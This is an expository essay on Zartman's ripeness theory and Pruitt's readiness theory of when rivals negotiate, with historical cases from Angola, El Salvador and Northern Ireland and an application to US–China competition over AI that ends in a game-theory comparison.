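# Ripeness theory and US–China negotiations on AI

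## What ripeness theory claims

The central claim of ripeness theory is that rivals begin to negotiate in earnest only when both believe they are in a damaging deadlock and both see a possible way out. The American political scientist I. William Zartman (1932–2025) developed the theory from the early 1980s onwards, mostly by studying wars and outsiders' attempts to mediate them.

Ripeness theory addresses the question of why rivals often turn a proposal down for years and then accept it, or something close to it, with little change in its terms. The American diplomat Chester Crocker had promoted his peace plan for south-western Africa for nearly eight years before South Africa, Angola and Cuba agreed to it, the Los Angeles Times reported in *8-Year Struggle Against Skeptics* (1988). One kind of explanation, which focuses on the substance of a deal, is that rivals settle when somebody finds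 the right terms, either a midpoint between their positions or a cleverer formula that leaves both better off than splitting the difference would.

In *Ripeness*, a chapter for the US National Research Council, Zartman (2000) instead explains settlement by timing. Parties settle when their attempts to get what they want on their own are blocked and their current situation has become painful. They then take up proposals that have usually been available for a long time. Zartman does not claim that timing explains everything, since somebody still has to devise acceptable terms. He objects that scholars who study the substance of proposals had ignored timing altogether, and he argues that good terms achieve nothing when the parties are not yet looking for any.

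Diplomats had talked of ripe and unripe conflicts for decades, usually judging by feel. Zartman, who taught at Johns Hopkins University, tried to define ripeness in a way an observer could check, and Uppsala University's *In Memoriam* (2025) credits his worldwide reputation to this work. According to Amer, a scholar of the Cambodian conflict, Zartman in 1989 still described the ripe moment as a painful stalemate marked by a recent or impending catastrophe. Early versions of the definition also required each side to have a leader able to speak for it. In the 2000 chapter, Zartman no longer includes the catastrophe or the leader in the definition, which now consists of two perceptions.

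### The stalemate and the way out

A mutually hurting stalemate is a deadlock that neither party believes it can escalate out of and that both find painful, though not necessarily equally or for the same reasons. In *Timing Mediation Initiatives*, a 2010 handbook for mediators, Zartman and de Soto treat a failed escalation as the best evidence of stalemate, because an offensive that changes nothing shows that a party cannot win. Threats and war plans show only that it still hopes to. They judge pain by costs and losses, both in absolute terms and relative to what a party expected or had declared acceptable. They also count spending that crowds out something a government would rather buy.

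A deadlock does not always hurt the parties. In *Ripeness revisited*, Zartman (2007) describes a stable stalemate that suits them well enough. It keeps the future open and requires no risky decisions, so they don't search for a settlement.

The way out is the sense that a negotiated solution can be found and that the other side is willing to look for it. The parties need not have a particular solution in mind, but they do need some confidence that the other side will answer concessions with concessions, which Zartman calls requitement. A party that is hurting badly but expects nothing in return for its concessions has no reason to offer any.

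Zartman explains the reasoning in terms of costs and benefits, using two standard games. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers continued mutual conflict to conceding while the other fights on, so neither concedes. In a game of chicken, mutual conflict is the worst outcome, worse even than conceding alone. A hurting stalemate is the point at which both sides come to rank deadlock last. Each would still prefer the other to concede, however, which is one way to explain why pain does not lead the parties to negotiate unless they expect each other to reciprocate.

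### The six propositions

Zartman condenses the theory into six propositions. In plain words they run as follows.

1. Ripeness is necessary for negotiations to begin, with or without a mediator, but it does not guarantee that they will.
2. A conflict is ripe when both parties perceive that they are in a hurting stalemate and perceive the possibility of a negotiated solution.
3. A hurting stalemate has objective and subjective elements. Only the subjective ones are necessary, and they are enough for the stalemate to exist.
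4. An observer can conclude that a conflict is ripe on finding that the parties express pain, impasse and an inability to bear further escalation, that these expressions relate to evidence such as casualties and material costs, and that the parties also express a sense of a way out.
5. Once a conflict is ripe, a mediator can turn the moment into negotiations. If only the objective elements are present, a mediator can try to make the parties feel the stalemate and its pain.
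6. A mutually enticing opportunity, meaning a prospect attractive enough to pull both parties into an agreement and keep them there, is necessary for talks to continue to a successful end, but it does not guarantee one.

A ripe moment that passes without talks is not evidence against the first proposition, because somebody has to seize the moment and often nobody does. Ripeness can last for years or only weeks, and Zartman thinks that missing the chance tends to end it sooner, as the parties lose faith in negotiation or regain hope of winning. A serious negotiation between parties who felt no stalemate would count against the proposition. But governments also talk to rest their armies or placate an ally. Zartman excludes such talks from the theory, while admitting that at the outset an observer can hardly tell them apart from sincere ones. Some critics have called the theory circular for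 similar reasons.

The theory identifies the conditions that must be in place before talks can usefully begin, but it does not predict when a conflict will ripen. Zartman thought social science could not make stronger predictions without assuming that people are not free to choose badly.

The theory is also about how negotiations begin, not how they turn out. If parties enter talks at a ripe moment and fail to agree, or sign a ceasefire that collapses a year later, that does not contradict the first five propositions. Zartman adds only that the sense of stalemate has to persist during the talks, since a party that regains hope of winning will leave them.

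Because a mutually hurting stalemate depends on what leaders perceive, it can exist on flimsy evidence, or fail to exist when the impasse is plain to everyone else. Facts still matter because they make the perception more likely, and because a mediator or an adversary can point to them. Anyone trying to judge a live conflict therefore needs to look at what leaders say and do. Zartman and de Soto write that the perfect evidence would be a government announcing that it was in a painful stalemate and had decided to try something else. They warn that real evidence is usually much fainter, such as a small change in stock phrases, a leak, or a trial balloon that another official denies the same day. Some leaders who perceive a stalemate do not disclose it.

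A catastrophe helps make a conflict ripe but isn't required. Zartman compares the stalemate to a plateau and the catastrophe to a precipice. A disaster that has just happened, or that the parties have narrowly avoided or see coming, shows them that things can get much worse, or sets a deadline. The suffering doesn't need to have peaked either. In Zartman's example, South Africa's government and its opponents negotiated an end to white rule between 1990 and 1994 because both foresaw a catastrophe, not because of the casualties they were already suffering. He concedes that such cases are uncommon among major conflicts. Once a dispute has passed its early stage, the parties tend to recognize the stalemate late, after they have tried everything else.

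### Who can speak, and what replaces pain

Zartman's definition of ripeness once included a valid spokesman, a leader who can speak for one side and deliver its compliance. He removed this element because it concerns how a party is organised, while the stalemate and the way out concern what a party perceives. He still writes that productive negotiations can neither begin nor end well without such leaders. The revised definition is slightly awkward because a conflict may count as ripe even when nobody on one side has the authority to act on it.

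The mutually enticing opportunity addresses a different problem, which is that pain is a poor basis for a lasting agreement. In his 2007 essay Zartman separates a minimal formula that stops the violence from a formula that deals with the issues in dispute. Parties who want only to cut their losses tend to settle for the minimal formula, and the agreement fails when one of them comes to think it can break the stalemate after all. He cites Vietnam between 1973 and 1975, and the agreement that South Africa and Angola reached at Lusaka in 1984. To prevent this, negotiators have to develop the vague way out they began with into terms that both sides prefer to the status quo. Pain pushes the parties into negotiations, and an attractive settlement has to pull them toward a lasting agreement. Zartman hoped to show that attraction could also start negotiations, but he found few examples, among them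 the Madrid talks on the Middle East in the early 1990s. The psychologist Dean Pruitt later included both push and pull in his own version of the theory, called readiness theory.

### Angola and Namibia, 1987–88

In the 1980s South Africa controlled Namibia and fought across Namibia's northern border in Angola, where Cuban troops and Soviet arms supported the government against the rebel movement UNITA. Crocker, US assistant secretary of state for Africa from 1981 to 1989, proposed linking the two problems, so that South Africa would leave Namibia and the Cubans would leave Angola. Crocker (2023) recalled in a lecture, *Like scorpions in a bottle*, that a detailed UN plan for Namibian independence had existed since 1978. The Angolans and Cubans called the link immoral and illegal. South Africa maintained that it did not have to do anything until the Cubans had left. Crocker needed nearly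 seven years to get agreement on the link itself.

The proposal was public in the meantime. In March 1985 Crocker was offering a compromise between the Angolan and South African versions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Offers Compromise Plan on Namibia* (1985).

The war changed in the autumn of 1987, when the Angolan army launched a large offensive with Soviet support that failed disastrously. Fidel Castro went to Moscow that November and asked to take over both the fighting and the diplomacy. He then increased the Cuban force in Angola from 25,000 to 50,000. South Africa still had superior artillery and mobility but had lost control of the air. Neither side could move the front line around the town of Cuito Cuanavale. Crocker, whose memoir Zartman quotes at length, judged that the clashes in the south-east from November 1987 and in the south-west from May 1988 ended in a draw.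 Both sides could still escalate, but that would have meant a direct war between South Africa and Cuba, which neither wanted.

The war hurt each party differently. South Africa was spending money on it and losing white conscripts, whose deployment had become controversial at home. The country's isolation was also making foreign loans hard to get. The *Los Angeles Times* described Angola's economy as desperate. The Soviet Union wanted to spend less in Africa and urged its allies to negotiate. Cuba had an expeditionary force an ocean away in a country in chaos.

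Crocker's formula supplied the way out because it let each side present its departure as an achievement. Over a private lunch in the summer of 1988, the Cuban negotiator told Crocker that his government wanted to leave with honour, having helped to free Namibia. Crocker asked him to repeat this in front of the South Africans. He refused because it would be a concession, and Crocker replied that peace consists of reciprocal concessions. The Cubans wanted to leave and accepted the link, but they still lacked requitement, the trust that the other side would give something in return if they admitted either.

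The three governments had first met face to face with the Americans in London in early May. On 20 July they announced fourteen agreed principles, according to Africa Portal's *Angola/Namibia*. They signed the final agreement in December.

The case fits the theory well, though not perfectly. The London meeting came several weeks before the late-June clashes that, in Crocker's view, confirmed the military stalemate. Crocker also called the stalemate both a cause and a reflection of political decisions, so the talks were not simply a result of the fighting. The comparison with Lusaka is also open to more than one reading, because the 1988 talks had both better timing and a more complete set of parties. Zartman attributes the Lusaka failure to an agreement that rested on pain alone. But Cuba was not a party to that agreement. Africa Portal's *Brief Report No.69* (2023), the online copy of a paper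 written in mid-1988, stresses that the July principles were the first agreement to include the Cubans, whose presence most worried South Africa.

Some observers did not consider the war a draw. In October 1988 the periodical *Phambili* argued that a changed balance of forces had driven South Africa to negotiate, with Cuban and Angolan troops in control of the Namibian border. If only South Africa faced defeat, the stalemate was not mutual. Neither account is neutral, since it suited Crocker to describe a settlement without losers and *Phambili* to describe a South African defeat. The Cuban's remarks at lunch favour Crocker's account, because Cuba would have had less reason to be so keen to leave if it had been confident of winning more.

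### El Salvador after November 1989

In El Salvador the stalemate existed for years before both sides acted on it. The Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front (FMLN), a coalition of five armed revolutionary groups, had fought the US-backed government since the start of the 1980s. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl thought the war was a draw as early as 1984. *El Salvador's Negotiated Revolution* (Karl 1992) explains that Washington would not let the rebels win, Congress would not pay for the kind of war that might have destroyed them, and the Salvadoran army could not defeat them alone.

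By 1989 the war had also killed tens of thousands of people and displaced a quarter of the population. Income per head had fallen back to its 1975 level, and the real minimum wage was little more than a third of its 1980 level. In a September 1987 poll, 83.3 per cent of Salvadorans said they wanted a negotiated end to the war. Yet talks failed in 1984, 1986 and 1987. Each time, the government demanded that the rebels disarm and enter the existing political system, and the rebels demanded a share of power before any election. The case illustrates the third proposition well, because almost everyone could see the deadlock and suffering, but the people who could end the war did not act on them.

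The rebels changed their minds first. One of their commanders, Joaquín Villalobos, spoke of a "strategic equilibrium" in 1987, and in January 1989 the FMLN dropped its demand for a share of power before elections. The newly elected president, Alfredo Cristiani, offered dialogue, but the high command refused to discuss military reform. Talks that autumn collapsed after a bomb killed ten people at a trade union's headquarters.

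On 11 November 1989 the FMLN launched the largest offensive of the war and carried it into the capital. The population did not rise up, and the rebels learned that they could not take power by insurrection. But the army could not keep them out of the wealthy Escalón district, and business families who had supported the war concluded that the army could no longer protect them. Soldiers then murdered six Jesuit priests, and the US Congress began to debate cutting off the aid the army depended on. De Soto, the UN official who mediated the talks that followed, later wrote that the offensive "codified the existence of a mutually hurting stalemate".

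That is Zartman's phrase, and de Soto later wrote a handbook with him, so de Soto's testimony is not an independent test. Karl's is stronger evidence. She acknowledges the fall of the Berlin Wall, a new administration in Washington and Cristiani's election, but considers the offensive and the murders more important than any of them. The rebels' intentions are less clear. The FMLN maintained that it attacked to force the government to negotiate, while others thought it was trying to win the war, and the magazine Envío asked an FMLN commander about the disagreement in an interview. Ripeness does not depend on which view is right, because either an attack meant to force talks or a failed attempt at victory could have taught both sides that neither would win.

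The way out was to exchange reforms for peace. De Soto explained in an interview in Accord's *Harnessing incentives for peace* (2008) that the government mainly wanted the war to end and the rebels wanted far-reaching change. He told the FMLN that he could obtain part of what it had taken up arms for, and told the government that he could help it bring the war to a lasting end if it accepted the reforms. In Geneva in April 1990, the two sides agreed to settle political questions before a ceasefire, and the FMLN promised to dissolve as an armed force once the talks succeeded. Both sides also promised not to abandon the talks. Envío's *El Salvador* (1991) highlights this clause because other peace processes in the region lacked it. A month later, in Caracas, they agreed on a seven-topic agenda that included the armed forces.

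The talks then stalled over military reform for most of a year, and the army's willingness to bargain rose and fell with American military aid. Congress halved the aid in October 1990, and according to Karl, the officers began to negotiate more seriously. President Bush restored it early in 1991, after the FMLN had shot down a helicopter and killed three Americans. The army again believed that it could escape reform, and the negotiations made little progress. The two sides agreed on constitutional changes in April 1991 and on a ceasefire in December. On 16 January 1992, at Chapultepec Castle in Mexico City, they signed a treaty to end a war that had killed more than 75,000 people. The treaty cut the army, created a new police force and opened politics to the former rebels.

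## Tests, objections and the readiness version

The oldest objection to ripeness theory is that it is circular. Most of the people who called Angola and El Salvador ripe already knew that the talks there had succeeded. An analyst who calls a moment ripe because talks succeeded, and then says they succeeded because the moment was ripe, has explained nothing. *Evaluating "Ripeness" and "Hurting Stalemate" in Mediated International Conflicts* (Schrodt, Yilmaz and Gerner, 2003) quotes the psychologist Jeffrey Rubin's version of the complaint: "a ripe moment exists, by definition, when efforts at de-escalation are successful!" Failed talks don't count against such a theory either, because its defenders can blame bad timing.

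In *Ripeness of Conflict*, Kleiboer (1994) examined the foundations and usefulness of three versions of ripeness, by Zartman and the American scholars Richard Haass and Stephen Stedman. Zartman counts her among several critics who say the idea is circular. She proposed replacing ripeness with willingness, but he objects that this keeps perception and drops the stalemate that is supposed to change the parties' minds.

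His main reply is that ripeness is distinct from its results. A researcher can look for the signs in his fourth proposition whether or not any talks follow. Many ripe moments also pass unused, so ripeness cannot just mean success.

The logic is sound. An analyst could record that two governments complain of the costs, doubt that they can win and speak of a possible deal, then wait to see what happens. But Schrodt and colleagues point out that scholars and diplomats have mostly used the idea to explain afterwards why some mediators did better than others. Much of the testimony Zartman collects has the same weakness. Crocker and de Soto wrote about their successes years later, and Crocker called correct timing "a matter of feel and instinct".

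At least one of his examples is a judgement made before the outcome was known. In August 1995, after a Croatian offensive had set back the Serbs, an American official told the *New York Times* that it was a good time to try for talks, because the Serbs were on the run and that would not last. The parties to the Bosnian war reached an agreement that November. But experienced diplomats have also disagreed about when Yugoslavia was ready for talks. James Baker, then US secretary of state, visited Belgrade in June 1991 as the country was breaking up, and reported that serious talks would have to wait until the parties felt more urgency and danger. Richard Holbrooke, who negotiated the 1995 agreement, later called this a crucial misreading.

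Leaders also have good reason to hide the signs. Eric Min, in *Words of War*, calculates that about 83 per cent of days in wars between states pass without negotiations. He argues that governments hold back largely because offering to talk can make them look weak to the enemy and to their own people. In February 1964 Fidel Castro sent President Lyndon Johnson a private message expressing hope for negotiations, and added that Johnson should not take this for weakness. A government with this worry is unlikely to announce that a stalemate is hurting it. Its public defiance is therefore poor evidence that it sees no stalemate, and an observer who cannot read its private messages may not learn that its view has changed until talks begin.

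Excluding insincere talks also makes the theory harder to test. Min argues that governments often negotiate without wanting an agreement, for instance to improve their position in the next round of fighting. An analyst who finds negotiations without a stalemate can always dismiss them as insincere, unless the analyst has defined sincerity beforehand. *When Can Conflicts Be Resolved?*, a critique in the journal *Civil Wars*, argues that the theory and the information needed to apply it are subjective, and rejects the claim that the theory can help predict when a conflict is ripe. That goes slightly too far, since the definition of ripeness does specify what an observer should look for, even if the signs are usually faint.

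### What the statistical tests found

Researchers looking for a harder test have mostly stopped trying to infer what leaders think and have counted events instead. Mooradian and Druckman (1999), in *Hurting Stalemate or Mediation?*, studied the conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh, a mainly Armenian region of Azerbaijan, from 1990 to 1995. They scored nearly 4,000 events from +3, for a significant step toward peace, to −3, for substantial violence against an adversary. They then compared the violence before and after each of six attempts to get Armenia, Azerbaijan and Nagorno-Karabakh to negotiate.

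None of the six mediations made a difference to the violence, but it did change significantly between the months before and the months after the heavy fighting of April 1993 to February 1994. Mooradian and Druckman estimate that about 15,000 of some 25,000 deaths occurred in 1993 and 1994 (reported in Caucasus Edition, 2011). They conclude that the results support the hurting stalemate as a condition for a ceasefire. The result fits the theory, but it comes from one war, and the scores measure violence rather than anyone's view of it. The scores might look much the same if one side had stopped fighting because it had taken the land it wanted.

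Schrodt and colleagues used a similar method on four sets of conflicts: Israel and the Palestinians, Israel and Lebanon, the former Yugoslavia, and the West African wars in Liberia and Sierra Leone. They used a computer program to extract events from between 13 and 24 years of news-agency reports for each set and sort them into types, such as material conflict or negotiation. They then measured how negotiation in a given month correlated with conflict up to twenty months before and after. If a hurting stalemate leads to talks and the talks relieve it, conflict should be high before negotiations and low some time after them.

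The amount of conflict did not follow this pattern, because it was high before negotiations and stayed high afterwards. A measure of change worked better. The researchers subtracted the number of conflict events in an earlier six-month period from the number in the latest six months. In their main comparison, the earlier period ended eight months before. In the Balkans and Lebanon, negotiation tended to coincide with a rise in conflict on this measure. Between Israel and the Palestinians, the rise came about a year before the negotiations, and in West Africa it came after them. In all four cases, conflict then declined relative to its earlier level, generally between eight and sixteen months after the negotiations.

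They call their results a mixed success, which seems fair. They tried many indicators before finding one that worked, and they chose the eight-month gap partly because of a journalist's chance remark about how long diplomacy takes. When they measured cooperation instead of conflict, the pattern was much the same in three of the four cases. They suspect that news agencies cover a region closely during bloodshed and then lose interest, so events of every kind appear to decline. A rise in conflict is also an odd sign of stalemate, because it means the parties are still escalating. That seems closer to the approaching catastrophe in Zartman's early definition than to a deadlock.

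A later study, Ruhe's *Anticipating mediated talks* (2015), comes closer to testing the theory's central idea, that pain leads to talks only when neither side expects to win. Ruhe examined low-intensity African conflicts between 1993 and 2004. He reasoned that a party with a good chance of victory does not mind intense fighting, because it expects the harm to fall on its opponent. More intense fighting should therefore make mediation more likely only when neither side is close to winning. His data supported this, and his model predicted the start of mediation with high accuracy.

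Ruhe could not observe each side's chances directly. In a shorter account, *What Are the Prospects of Preventive Diplomacy?* (2015), he explains that the location of the fighting can indicate how strong the rebels are. When fighting intensified near the capital, mediated talks became more likely. When it intensified far away, where the rebels were probably weak and the government meant to crush them, talks became less likely. Inside the capital, where the rebels might have been about to win, intensity made no difference. He warns that these are correlations, and that leaders are unlikely to decide whether to negotiate based on how far the fighting is from the capital.

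Other results are harder to reconcile with the idea of a stalemate that both sides feel. *Battle Stalemates and Rebel Negotiation Attempts in Civil Wars* (Pechenkina and Thomas, 2020) followed 63 pairs of governments and rebel groups in Africa month by month between 1997 and 2010. Rebels proposed negotiations sooner after a run of drawn battles. But only rebel victories, not drawn battles, predicted when formal talks began, which suggests that a deadlock makes rebels want to talk while governments wait until they start to lose. Zartman has a partial answer, because he also describes the stalemate as a moment when the stronger party's advantage is slipping and the weaker party is gaining. This description fits the finding, but it could also apply to almost any war that is not entirely one-sided. *Moments mûrs pour résoudre un conflit* (2022) cites three scholars, including J. Michael Greig,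 who think the theory overrates the hurting stalemate as a reason mediation begins.

The start of mediation seems easier to predict than its outcome. Clayton and Gleditsch (2014), in *Will we see helping hands?*, tested their model on cases they had not used to build it, which is a stricter test than fitting past data. Using features of the conflict and its history, they predicted fairly well when mediation would occur, but notably less well whether it would succeed. They suggest that success depends more on private information and on how mediation changes it. Greig (2001), in *Moments of Opportunity*, studied mediation between enduring rivals, states with a long history of confrontation. The conditions that favoured short-term success differed significantly from those that improved the relationship over a longer period. Both findings are consistent with Zartman's view that the push into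 talks and the pull toward a lasting settlement have different sources.

Together, these studies give moderate support to the claim that losses matter most when victory looks unlikely, but less to the claim that ripeness is necessary. A correlation can show that talks are more likely under some condition, but to test whether that condition is necessary, researchers have to look for serious talks that began without it. High accuracy can also mislead when the event is rare. By Min's figures, a forecaster who predicted no talks on every day of every war between states would be right about five times in six. All of this evidence comes from armed conflicts, where researchers can count battles and deaths and use them as an indirect measure of what leaders think.

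### When pain hardens resistance

Added pain can strengthen a party's will to resist instead of pushing its leaders toward talks. This is the hardening reaction, which Zartman calls a resistant reaction. Some of it is ordinary persistence, because few governments give in before trying to break out of a difficulty. Pressure also leads a party to think worse of its opponent, which makes greater sacrifice seem justified. The effect is strongest among people who see the conflict in religious or ideological terms. They can take suffering as confirmation that their cause is right, and they see agreeing to talk as a betrayal of it.

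Zartman's main example is the Iran hostage crisis. Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and Iran did not release the last 52 American hostages until January 1981. President Jimmy Carter's administration froze Iranian assets and imposed sanctions, expecting rising costs to make Iran bargain. According to the research on which Zartman draws, Iran's leaders wanted the United States to recognize that it had wronged Iran, and they took every new measure as proof that it had not done so. They would not negotiate as long as the United States appeared to be applying pressure.

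An older explanation of the delay is that Iran would not bargain until its 1980 parliamentary election, because until then the hostages were worth more to its leaders in captivity than free. This explanation does not require a hardening reaction. Zartman does not clearly choose between the two, and he concedes that Carter may have eventually succeeded more because the hostages were losing value than because of how he applied pressure. The case shows how pressure could have delayed a settlement, but it can't establish how much of the delay pressure caused.

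This possibility undermines any simple rule that more pain brings talks. An outsider who adds pressure may bring a settlement closer or push it further away, and often cannot tell which. Some resistance is normal at first, so a government that is hardening its position can behave the same way as one that will give way next month. The same uncertainty applies to any policy of pressure, including American export controls on chips for China.

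The hardening reaction also weakens his defence against the charge of circularity. An analyst can count talks that follow pain as support for the theory, and can explain away defiance by calling the party a true believer. Zartman thinks an observer can usually recognize true believers by their language and circumstances, but he admits that he has no independent way to identify the cultures that are supposed to produce them. He also notes that in the 1991 war over Kuwait, his other main example, the United States was not interested in negotiating either, so Iraqi defiance cannot fully explain why the two sides did not bargain.

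He offers only modest practical advice. Contrition has occasionally worked where pressure did not, as when the United States dealt with North Korea over the captured ship *Pueblo*, but he doubts anyone would adopt it as a general policy. He expects negotiations with true believers to take longer, but thinks that even they, or their followers, eventually tire of hardship.

### Readiness as a matter of degree

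Pruitt's readiness theory deals with some of these problems by assessing each party separately, where Zartman asks whether the two parties, as a pair, are in a particular condition. In *Whither Ripeness Theory?* (2005), Pruitt treats readiness as a quantity that can rise and fall. The readier a party is, the more likely it is to propose negotiations or accept an invitation to them. Readiness depends on the party's motivation to end the conflict and its optimism about what negotiation can achieve.

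*Prenegotiation Development of Optimism in Intractable Conflict* (Pruitt, 2015) explains where each of these comes from. Motivation grows when a party sees that it is not winning, and grows further when it sees that it is losing. It also grows when the losses or risks of the conflict become intolerable, so a party may want to settle because of what it fears as well as what it has already suffered. Pressure from a powerful third party also increases readiness, in proportion to the third party's strength and how hard it pushes.

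Optimism is the belief that negotiation will lead to an agreement both sides can accept. In the three peace processes that Pruitt compared, it came mainly from secret, informal contacts before the official negotiations. The parties first learned about each other's aims and worries. They developed what the psychologist Herbert Kelman calls working trust, the belief that the other side seriously wants to escape the conflict and will make concessions to do so. Working trust does not require the parties to like each other. They then drafted an outline of the eventual agreement, which showed them that a middle ground existed.

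A second secret channel raised optimism further. A conciliatory message that arrives by two separate routes is harder to dismiss as one messenger's invention, and it suggests that several people on the other side agree with it. *Battles and Bargains* (2021), a study of civil wars, argues that each side also watches whether the other escalates or reduces its violence immediately after negotiations. A party that sees an escalation concludes that its opponent was acting in bad faith or could not control its own people.

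Motivation and optimism both have to be present. A government has little reason to negotiate if it is desperate to end a conflict but sees no hope of agreement, or if it is hopeful about agreement but content with the conflict. As long as both are present, it seems that more of one can make up for less of the other. Pruitt allows an exception when outside pressure is strong enough to force parties into talks about which they have no optimism. He also thinks that exploratory contacts need less readiness than full negotiations, which helps explain how optimism can start from almost nothing. A party can risk a discreet conversation before it believes a deal is possible, and the conversation can then give it reason to believe so.

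### The central coalition and Northern Ireland

Parties also contain people who disagree about whether to negotiate. Stedman's study of Rhodesia's transition to independence as Zimbabwe, which Zartman discusses, found that some parties could enter talks without perceiving a stalemate, and that a party's foreign patron might perceive one instead. It also found that the soldiers' view counted most. Pruitt builds such divisions into the theory by placing everyone involved on a political spectrum that runs from one side's extremists to the other's. The people in the middle who are ready to negotiate form a central coalition with members from both sides, and the broader it is, the riper the conflict.

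How broad the central coalition must be depends on who is left out. If the extremists on one side are well organised or armed, the coalition has to include more of that side, either to bring them in or to stop them from wrecking the talks. Zartman's valid spokesman has to deliver one side's compliance, and examining the central coalition is a way to check whether any leader has enough support to do that.

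Northern Ireland is one of Pruitt's three cases. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) fought for the nationalists, who were mostly Catholic and considered themselves Irish. The unionists, who were mostly Protestant and considered themselves British, had long dominated the province. Neither the British government nor Sinn Féin, the IRA's political arm, could easily admit to talking to the other. Pruitt describes them communicating through a chain of four participants instead. The head of Sinn Féin spoke to the leader of the Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP), a moderate nationalist party. The SDLP leader spoke to officials of the Irish Republic, who spoke to the British government. At the two ends of the chain, Sinn Féin consulted the IRA, and Britain consulted the leaders of the main unionist party.

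The conversations in this chain lasted about nine years before formal negotiations began. British intelligence also exchanged messages with Sinn Féin's deputy leader through an intermediary. That channel closed when a reporter exposed it and embarrassed both leaderships, but the longer chain continued. The process ended in the Good Friday Agreement of 1998. The chain looks very much like a central coalition forming, because each participant dealt with a neighbour on the political spectrum and nobody had to negotiate directly with an enemy.

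Zartman's theory can explain why the parties eventually negotiated, since the IRA came to realise that it could not beat the British and the violence was hurting everyone. It explains less about the nine years beforehand, because it treats a conflict as either ripe or unripe and holds that the search for an agreement cannot begin until it is ripe. According to readiness theory, the parties gradually became more willing to negotiate, at different speeds, and the early contacts helped make them so. The theory also fits El Salvador, where the army became readier to bargain when Congress cut American aid and less ready when the aid was restored.

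Pruitt adds that the process was so slow partly because Sinn Féin needed British cooperation to win equal status for nationalists, while the British and the unionists needed nothing from Sinn Féin except an end to the attacks. In South Africa and in the Israeli–Palestinian talks near Oslo, each side believed that the other could help it with something important. White South African leaders, for example, thought that only the African National Congress could calm the revolt in the townships and persuade foreign governments to lift sanctions. In both cases the delegates met in person and became friendly, and the Oslo contacts turned into official negotiations after five meetings in about four months. Israel's expectation of help was enough to start the talks, but the agreement didn't last. Pruitt believes Israel was wrong about what it would gain, because the Palestine Liberation Organization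 did not prevent a new uprising or hold back its rival Hamas.

Pruitt claims that readiness theory fits more historical cases than the original. This is probably true, but partly because a theory in which everything is a matter of degree rules out fewer outcomes. Pruitt also gives no threshold at which a party becomes ready enough. He developed the theory while studying the Oslo talks and then used it to pick out the important events in South Africa and Northern Ireland. All three cases ended in agreements, so they cannot show how often motivated and optimistic parties fail to start negotiating. He calls the resulting ideas speculative. He also acknowledges that readiness theory, like Zartman's, explains past peace processes better than it predicts future ones and concentrates on conflicts between two parties.

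Readiness theory is better suited than ripeness theory to studying a live conflict because the observer has to examine each government separately. In *Ripeness and Readiness Theories in International Conflict Resolution*, Cantekin recommends applying readiness theory first, then ripeness theory to see how the two positions fit together. This way, an observer can record that one government is strongly motivated but expects nothing from talks, while the other is hopeful but in no hurry. Under ripeness theory alone, the observer would record only that the conflict is unripe.

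## Applying the theory to a rivalry without fighting

Zartman and Pruitt worked mainly on wars and armed uprisings, in which leaders can see whether an offensive has moved the front and how many people it has killed. The United States and China are each trying to build more capable AI than the other, and neither has attacked the other over it. The definition of ripeness does not mention violence, so the theory could in principle cover such a rivalry. But Zartman did not explain what stalemate, escalation and pain would mean in a race to build technology. An analyst has to infer this from his definitions, some of which fit such a race badly.

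### Stalemate, escalation and pain in a race

A party to a war escalates by sending more troops or attacking somewhere new. A government in a technology race can escalate by building faster, with more money, chips and electricity. It can also try to hold its rival back, as the United States does when it restricts exports of advanced chips to China.

The results of building AI faster are harder to interpret than those of an offensive. The Salvadoran rebels learned from their failed 1989 offensive that they could not take power by insurrection. If a country doubles its spending on AI and its rival stays just as close behind, the country's leaders learn much less, because they still have better AI than before and can hope that the next doubling will widen the gap. Zartman and de Soto considered failed escalation the best evidence of stalemate, but a race seldom produces such clear failures.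 Efforts to hold a rival back are more like an offensive, because both sides can see whether the rival keeps advancing.

In an AI race, a stalemate would mean that neither government expects to gain a decisive lead, an advantage large enough that the rival could no longer catch up or resist. This can be true even while both sides are advancing quickly. Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be to provide such a lead, or whether any system could. Leaders can therefore accept that the two countries are level today and still expect to gain a decisive lead later.

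A race already causes some pain, through spending, electricity use and lost trade. The greatest harms that people fear, such as a disastrous accident or a war, may never happen. The theory allows for pain that the parties only foresee, as in South Africa. An AI agreement made before any disaster would be an early settlement, but Zartman noted that few if any scholars had studied such settlements or the part that long-range calculations play in them. He thought preventive diplomacy unpromising, because ripeness is hard to achieve so far ahead. He accepted that parties might recognise a stalemate while a conflict was still at a low level, when it is usually easier to start solving problems, but he had little evidence that they do.

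Unlike war, which mostly destroys things, a race also brings benefits while it continues. AI developers sell products and armed forces acquire new tools, even in a country that never takes the lead. An even race could therefore become what Zartman called a stable stalemate. Some of the benefits go to people who are not accountable for the risks. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), an essay that Henry Kissinger co-wrote, points out that private companies are driving AI development and competing fiercely with one another. American companies would probably go on racing each other even if both governments thought the contest between them was a draw.

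Negotiators can end a war, but the United States and China would still compete in AI after almost any agreement. Their talks would more likely aim to limit part of the race or protect both countries from a shared danger. The two governments could be ready for such a modest agreement long before they were ready to end the rivalry, so an analyst who calls the moment ripe has to specify what kind of deal they mean.

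### From a prisoner's dilemma to a game of chicken

Zartman compared the onset of a hurting stalemate to a change from a prisoner's dilemma to a game of chicken. He did not list the payoffs, but both games have standard ones. If those payoffs applied to a technology race in which each side can either keep racing or accept limits, one side would rank the outcomes as follows.

| Outcome for one side | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
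|---|---|---|
| It races and the rival accepts limits | Best | Best |
| Both accept limits | Second | Second |
| Both race | Third | Worst |
| It accepts limits and the rival races | Worst | Third |

Only the two worst outcomes swap places, but this changes what each side should do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival accepts limits, racing gets a side its best outcome instead of its second best, and if the rival races, racing too avoids the worst outcome. Both sides therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did.

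In the game of chicken, each side does best by choosing the opposite of what its rival chooses. A side that expects its rival to race should accept limits, because a race between the two is the worst outcome. If it is sure its rival will accept limits, it does better by racing, so mutual restraint is not stable. The stable outcomes are the two in which one side races and the other accepts limits.

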